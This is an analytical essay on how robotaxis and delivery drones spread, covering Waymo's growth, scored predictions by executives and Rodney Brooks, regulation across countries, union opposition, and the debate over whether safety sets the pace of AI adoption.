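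The freeway halt probably caused most of the summer dip. Weaker demand in the first cities probably explains part of the underlying slowdown in growth, and regulatory delay could explain the rest. The regulatory explanation can be tested, because the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 after the August approval. If rides jump as they did in mid-2024, the lack of new territory was holding Waymo back. November's freeway ban will make the result harder to interpret, since trips in the new suburbs are often long.

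### The share of all travel

Californians drive a little over 300 billion miles a year, or about 80 billion a quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there between July and September, about 0.04 per cent of the quarterly total. Its 51 million driverless miles across the country in the second quarter were about 0.006 per cent of all driving.

The share is larger when only ride-hailing is counted. Donnelly cites state figures of 25 to 27 million Uber and Lyft trips a month in California, so Waymo's September total is about 6 per cent of ride-hailing trips there. YipitData's figure of 15 per cent for San Francisco and Los Angeles is higher because it measures money instead of trips and leaves out places Waymo doesn't serve.

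To reach 10 per cent of California's driving, robotaxis would have to multiply their miles by about 240, or almost eight doublings. That would take about three years at 2024's rate of growth and more than thirteen at 2026's. People would also have to give up driving their own cars, because taking over every ride-hailing trip would leave robotaxis with a small share of travel. Fehr & Peers, consultants hired by Uber and Lyft, found in 2019 that ride-hailing made up only about 2 to 3 per cent of the miles driven in six large metropolitan areas.

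Drones carry a similarly small share of parcels. If Amazon's drones delivered 5,000 parcels a day, they would carry about one of every 12,000 parcels Americans receive.

### Comparison with older technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner. The lag was about 40 years for cars and about 15 for mobile phones.

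Robotaxis reached the American public within thirteen years of the Urban Challenge, but that doesn't mean they spread faster than mobile phones. Comin and Hobijn averaged over 166 countries, many of them poor, and most countries still have no robotaxis. Their measure also ends when a country starts to use a technology, which may be decades before most people there have it. The spread of earlier technologies within the United States is a closer comparison.

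| Technology | Working demonstration | First public service or sale | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1893 | 1896 | Late 1920s, when more than half of families had one |
| Lift without an attendant | 1890s | 1890s in small buildings, about 1950 in large offices | 1970s |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 1983 | About 2002, when half of Americans had one |
| Robotaxi | 2007 | 2020 | Not yet |

Waymo's current doubling time of about 20 months would not be slow if it lasted. Registered cars in the United States also doubled about every 20 months between 1900 and 1910, rising from about 8,000 to 458,000. Their doubling time then lengthened to 29 months in the 1910s and 80 months in the 1920s. Mobile subscriptions doubled every 15 months in the late 1980s and every 22 months in the early 1990s. Waymo's slowdown is worrying because it came so early, when robotaxis still accounted for only a few hundredths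 of one per cent of driving.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as another comparison. It had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. That is growth of 38 per cent a year, or a doubling every 26 months, which Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls very high for any complex technology. Waymo's rides in California are still growing faster, although Brooks's figure describes the running total of launches, which changes more smoothly than a yearly rate.

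In some ways, robotaxis ought to spread faster than cars or phones did. Early motorists had to buy a car and then wait for paved roads and petrol stations, while a robotaxi passenger needs only a phone and existing streets. But robotaxis are less new to their users than phones were, because Uber already sells rides.

The automatic lift is the nearest parallel to the robotaxi, because it gave passengers the same journey without an attendant. Large office buildings kept their attendants for half a century after the push button was introduced, even though a lift runs in a closed shaft with nothing to hit. But lifts changed one building at a time, while a software update can improve a whole fleet of robotaxis overnight.

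All these comparisons leave out technologies that failed. Concorde carried its first paying passengers seven years after its first flight, a much shorter wait than for robotaxis, but airlines retired it in 2003. Quick progress from demonstration to service doesn't guarantee that a technology will become common.

### Scoring the promises

The table scores the best-known promises by what had happened by early December 2026.

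| Promise | Due | Result | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: rides for the general public | 2017 | Waymo, October 2020 | 3 |
| Musk: a car that drives itself anywhere | End of 2017 | Not yet | 9 so far |
| Baidu: public rides in driverless vehicles | 2018 | Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 4 |
| Waymo: driverless rides for the public | Early 2018 | October 2020 | Nearly 3 |
| GM: a fleet without steering wheels | 2019 | GM stopped work in 2024 | Abandoned |
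| Holman of GM: self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Waymo's service in Phoenix | On time, from one company |
| Ford: a taxi without a steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Lyft: most rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not yet | 5 so far |
| Bezos: home delivery by drone | 2017 or 2018 | American customers, December 2022 | 4 or 5 |

The companies that promised rides in particular places were three or four years late. Musk and Lyft promised far more, and neither promise has come true. McKinsey's more limited 2017 forecast, for Level 4 vehicles in particular places, was right.

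Amazon's British trial delivered its first parcel in December 2016, earlier than Bezos had estimated. But ten years later, Amazon's sites reach about 7.5 miles instead of the ten he described, and most orders take about an hour instead of half an hour.

Companies are still setting ambitious targets. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described a path to a million rides a week that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). By November the company had announced a little over half that number. To reach its goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, Amazon would have to double its present rate about every six months for more than four years. Waymo grew that fast in 2024 but could not keep up that pace for two years.

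### Brooks's dated forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens early, so it counts as correct even if the event happens much later or never. Brooks admits that he was too optimistic in several predictions he scores as correct.

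Brooks counted twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. His test was strict because he didn't count a service as driverless if people helped the cars remotely. In January 2026 he wrote that such help was believed to come every few miles, but remote-assistance stops were far less frequent in California's data for the following summer.

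Brooks's definition also affects whether his own prediction was right. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours would open in a major American city before 2021. Waymo opened its service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. That would make him wrong by less than three months if those suburbs count as a major city and remote assistance is allowed.

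His prediction about taxis that pick people up and drop them off wherever they like was much further off. He did not expect them in any major city before 2032, but in January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not count the prediction as a miss, because the service uses remote staff and the cars often stop some way from his house. Most passengers would probably say the prediction had failed.

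Brooks's forecasts about how far the service would spread have held up better. He expected driverless taxis in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and InsideEVs counted ten Waymo markets only after four opened in February 2026. He also said driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked that forecast correct eighteen months early, even after agreeing to count services with remote assistance. Waymo's 13 to 15 areas are far short of 50, though some include several of the 100 biggest cities, as the Phoenix area does with Mesa and Chandler.

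If remote assistance is allowed for the 50-city forecast, it should be allowed for the 2032 forecast too. By that standard, Brooks was too pessimistic about when the technology would work in one difficult city and about right on how slowly it would spread to others.

### Sceptical forecasts that failed

Sceptics also made some confident mistakes. In January 2024, three months after California suspended Cruise, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated sceptics as "ultimately validated" and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) might be near. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo gave 77,242 rides in the state that January and about twenty times as many in September 2026.

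Most car executives in 2015 thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away, but Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public five years later. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's car without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla began selling rides in it on a small scale that September.

Steven Shladover gave 2075 as the date for a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, and Mary Cummings gave a range of 2032 to 2047. No company sells such a car, so both forecasts are still open.

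## What held deployment back and what sped it up

Robotaxis and delivery drones arrived years later than their makers had promised. People variously blame unready technology, restrictive rules, high costs, public distrust, or investors who gave up too soon. Governments have applied very different rules to similar machines, so it is possible to test these explanations against each other. If rules were the main limit, permissive places should have had services years before strict ones.

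### Cars under loose and strict rules

The table gives the date each place first allowed cars to drive with nobody at the wheel, and the date the public could first ride in one there.

| Place | Legal without a driver | First driverless rides for the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No rule against it in 2017 | October 2020, Waymo | 3 years |
| Texas | 2017 | End of 2022, Cruise | 5 years |
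| Nevada | 2017 | September 2025, Zoox | 8 years |
| California | 2018, with a permit | February 2022, Cruise | Nearly 4 years |
| Florida | 2019 | January 2026, Waymo | 6½ years |
| Germany | 2021, with a permit | None | 5 years so far |
| Wuhan and Chongqing | August 2022, with a permit | August 2022, Baidu | None |
| Britain | May 2026, with a permit | None | 7 months so far |

In every American state listed, permission came years before service. A company with a working car could have carried passengers in Texas from 2017, but none did for five years. California had the strictest rules of the five states, yet it had public service before Texas, Nevada or Florida. Arizona was sixteen months ahead of California, partly because of Chandler's wide, dry streets. The clearest evidence that more than state rules delayed service is that Waymo took three years to go from its first driverless test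 in Arizona to public service there, though no state rule prevented it from opening sooner.

California now accounts for roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides. Its rules are stricter than those of Texas or Florida, but they did not keep Waymo out of San Francisco or Los Angeles, as the journalist Timothy Lee pointed out in Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. They did delay the company. Waymo waited about eight months for permission to charge for driverless rides, and almost nine months passed between the two approvals it needed for its 2026 expansion. Waymo kept giving rides during both waits, which together lasted under a year and a half.

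Faults in the cars caused some of the delays that regulators imposed. California suspended Cruise in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 because the companies had not fixed such faults.

Federal rules held back cars without steering wheels, delaying GM's Origin and Zoox's vehicle. Loose state rules have also affected where companies launch first, as with Tesla in Texas and Florida.

### Europe and China

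Germany's 2021 law lets Level 4 vehicles carry passengers in approved areas without a driver if a remote supervisor can approve unusual manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off. The federal motor authority must approve the vehicle, and the state government must approve the area. Five years later, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), nobody in Europe had launched a fully autonomous passenger service. The need for two approvals may make the German law less permissive than it looks, but Germany also had no car to approve. Volkswagen had planned to start a service in Hamburg by 2025 with software from Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

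The Berlin start-up Vay is a better example of a company held back by rules. Its staff drive cars by remote control to customers, who take the wheel for the trip and then hand the car back. Since a person always drives, Vay didn't have to wait for self-driving software. Communications of the ACM reported around the start of 2022 that Vay planned to launch in Europe, and perhaps the United States, that year. Vay launched in Las Vegas in January 2024, almost two years before German rules for remote driving took effect.

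Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Its provisions on passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the new permit allows trials with or without a safety driver, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the permit's first stage. Uber and the British start-up Wayve instead used the older private hire licence, which requires a licensed driver at the wheel who remains legally responsible. They began on 3 September with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other drivers, according to Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*.

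The cause of London's delay is unclear. The government can issue a permit there only if Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consents, and in October TfL had still not published guidance on how it would decide. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that this was why the government had missed its target of spring 2026. Kersley also found infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and limits in the technology. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) called the city, with its dense layout and many roundabouts, Uber's biggest real-world challenge yet. The London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would hold in London. Companies can already test there without TfL's consent, but until one publishes good results from London, outsiders can't tell whether TfL is delaying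 a car that is ready.

Chinese cities have courted robotaxi companies, and Baidu began selling driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing as soon as it had permits, but Waymo had opened its service in the Phoenix area nearly two years earlier. Baidu reached 250,000 rides in a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo. Such similar growth under very different governments suggests that both companies had been waiting for the software to mature. It is also evidence against cost as the main limit, because Baidu's car costs less than a fifth as much as Waymo's Jaguar, though lower Chinese fares cancel some of that advantage.

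China seems to be ahead in driverless delivery vans. Courier companies such as ZTO Express and J&T Express have deployed thousands of them between local depots and customers' homes, according to TechSpot's *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans causing chaos on Chinese streets*. The vans are slow and carry no passengers, so a mistake does less harm. China has been more careful with private cars. After a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier in March 2025, killing three students, regulators slowed carmakers' plans for more automated models. At the end of 2025, they approved Level 3 cars from only two companies, mainly for further testing.

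### Drones under loose and strict rules

Unlike with cars, places with permissive rules led by years in drone delivery. Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, but the FAA did not let it fly in the United States without observers until September 2023, almost seven years later. Wing opened its commercial service in Canberra in April 2019 and received similar FAA permission more than four and a half years later. The aircraft had improved in the meantime, but both companies had been making routine deliveries abroad for years.

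Rwanda's regulators had an easier problem than their American counterparts. Few small aircraft fly there, and the government was Zipline's customer as well as its regulator. A drone that cannot detect other aircraft is much less dangerous over Rwanda than over Dallas, so some of the American delay was a wait for detect-and-avoid technology. But the FAA began approving combinations of existing sensors in 2023, so by then it seems to have mainly lacked a procedure for evaluating them.

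Permission to fly was not enough on its own. Britain let Amazon test drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2016, but the trial never became a public service. Australia has allowed Wing's deliveries since 2019, yet the company's worldwide delivery rate seems not to have risen between 2022 and early 2026. Amazon's drones were still crashing in tests seven months after the FAA let the company fly them without observers.

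Deployment was broadly limited by reliability for cars and by regulation for drones, but Amazon is a large exception, because its aircraft was not dependable when regulators were ready to let it fly. Rules and cost are also hard to separate for drones, because the rules limit how many drones one person may supervise, and that number determines most of the cost of a delivery. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Badgi (2026) expects the FAA's Part 108 to make routine long-distance flights possible if the agency gets the safety design right. If deliveries don't rise sharply within a few years of the rule taking effect, cost and weak demand were probably holding them back too.

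### Money and liability

Lack of money is a poor explanation for slow deployment across the self-driving industry as a whole. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in self-driving vehicles by late 2022. Ford's chief executive put the figure at $100 billion that year. Both estimates are rough, but either is a large sum for an industry that then had almost no driverless service.

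Few owners, however, were willing to keep paying. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the pandemic pushed Uber and Lyft to sell their self-driving units. Ford and GM left later, after heavy losses. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which now leads the American market, and continued funding probably determined which company was still operating when the technology worked. Amazon has been just as patient with its drones. Funding kept both projects going but did not make the machines reliable.

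People also worried about who would pay after a crash. Communications of the ACM called liability and ethics perhaps the greatest hurdles. Rinehart thought the legal worries were overblown, because courts had already dealt with cruise control and other driver aids, and companies had settled cases since the first deaths. Waymo's low rate of insurance claims supports his view.

### What people tell pollsters

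In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent at the end of 2017 to 73 per cent in the spring of 2018, after the Tempe crash. It was still 68 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2025, when only 13 per cent said they would trust such a car. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent of Americans said widespread driverless cars would be a bad idea for society and 26 per cent said they would be a good one.

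Robotaxis spread despite this distrust. Between 2018 and 2025, fear fell by only twelve points, while Waymo went from no public driverless rides to hundreds of thousands a week. Its service was still small enough that 13 per cent of the adults in a large city was far more people than its cars there could carry. Many of its customers paid more than Uber would have charged. Distrust could still limit robotaxis once they need customers who are reluctant today.

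Public concern already affects politics. The London committee said TfL should demand more evidence, partly because the public wants stronger reassurance about driverless cars. People worry about jobs as well as safety. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) pointed to research at the University of California, San Diego, on the public's fear of job losses.

### Unions and cities

Organised opposition grew only after the cars began to work. Matthew Wansley, a lawyer for a start-up that wanted to test in Boston in 2016, told Lee that city and state officials had been helpful then. The fleets were too small to threaten anyone's job. In July 2025, when Waymo had only done some mapping and testing in Boston with safety drivers, the city council questioned the company for four hours. The next day, a councillor announced a proposal to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

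This opposition has been effective in Massachusetts. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, backed a state bill with the same requirement, as did the state police association, the state's labour federation and the App Drivers Union (*Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, Revere Journal, 2025). The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Summary of No. 25-25* describes a petition that would have put the rule to voters, but *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions* (Smith, 2026) mentions no such measure among those on the November ballot. Even without a vote, the unions won a concession. In the spring of 2026, after objections from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services (*Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts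 to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, Wilkins, 2026).

New York matters more because it is a much larger market. State law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which conflicts with self-driving cars, as an engineer told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE (2026)). In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have allowed robotaxis outside New York City, in places such as Buffalo and Albany (Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*). The city let Waymo's test of eight cars lapse on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has shown no eagerness to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper (2026)). The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo* credits the defeat to the taxi lobby, in a city with more than 100,000 for-hire drivers, and adds that Waymo's recalls gave opponents arguments against it.

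New York is the best case for the view that rules now limit robotaxis. People there take roughly 4.5 million app rides a week, and a tenth of those would nearly double Waymo's weekly total. But Waymo has not shown that it can drive in Manhattan without a person at the wheel, and it would have needed many more cars to provide those rides.

Other governments are considering limits short of a ban. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes a bill in Washington, D.C., that would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage empty driving. If 52 per cent of miles carry a rider, as in Waymo's California fleet in the summer of 2026, the tax would add about 29 cents to the cost of each mile with a rider. A New Jersey bill would require at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, a requirement Tesla's robotaxis don't meet.

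Much depends on which level of government decides. San Francisco's supervisors opposed robotaxis but had little power over them, so in 2023 they rejected a parking garage that Waymo wanted for its employees. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, twice vetoed bills backed by the Teamsters that would have required a person in heavy self-driving trucks. Andrew Miller argued that states or provinces should regulate the technology and cities never should. That would speed deployment but give cities less say over traffic and blocked streets, and San Francisco had documented problems with both.

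Lee argued that bans would probably lead to more deaths, and Waymo's injury record supports that claim for cities like those the company already serves. But the drivers object to losing their work, and the injury record has no bearing on that.

### Whether safety sets the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a more general explanation. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes four stages in which a method is invented, companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and their use spreads through society. Each stage takes time, and in dangerous work the need for safety slows them all. Self-driving cars are one of the paper's main examples. Better software allowed companies to test in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software.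 The game program AlphaZero learned in a similar loop by playing chess against itself, and surpassed every human player within hours. For cars, the process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

The rule of thumb for trials without failures shows how that limit works. After n miles without a serious failure, a company might still have up to 3m/n of them over the next m miles. If it will accept at most one, m cannot exceed n/3, so each round of driving can add only a third to the total distance. Multiplying the total by ten then takes about eight rounds. Waymo multiplied its driverless miles by 38 in the 32 months to June 2026. That would have taken nearly thirteen rounds, so it must also have relied on other evidence, such as minor crashes and simulation.

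Steven Shladover had reached a similar conclusion earlier in Scientific American. He wrote that assuring safety was the main technical challenge, that developers were not close to agreeing on how to do it, and that society had not yet decided how safe is safe enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare four companies. Waymo was cautious and Cruise more aggressive, Uber had a lax safety culture, and critics accused Tesla of using its customers as testers. They found that the safer companies did better commercially and thought that safety was the cause. Regulation played a "small but helpful role", mainly through the threat of losing a licence. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo, the most cautious, also had a very patient owner. Tesla has since opened robotaxi services without publishing the figures needed to tell whether it is an exception to the pattern.

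The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two had looked only at the most careful adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Its example was doctors, 76 per cent of whom, in one study, already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. That argument fits a tool that one person can start using alone, but so far it doesn't fit robotaxis, because a company needs a fleet, and crashes are public and easy to trace to it. Uber and Cruise, the aggressive companies, stopped developing robotaxis.

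Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the Princeton argument, suggested that countries with few rules could overtake careful ones. Drone delivery supports that idea, since Rwanda was years ahead of the United States. Self-driving cars mostly do not, because countries with few rules had to wait for the same software as everyone else.

The AI Futures Project also replies that learning to drive need not take decades, since some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Software needs much longer because it learns less from each example, which the group expects to improve. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on learning. But however quickly the software learns, a company must also show that its car is safe, which by RAND's calculation takes hundreds of millions of miles. States license teenagers without such proof because they have a century of experience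 with new drivers. They also accept that teenagers have several times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, but no government has yet been that lenient with self-driving cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a program cannot remove them by improving itself. Roads, licences and the time needed to build a safety record are such limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to the last step of their reasoning, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Self-driving cars can't settle that dispute, because they show only how a machine spreads when its mistakes can kill people who never agreed to use it.
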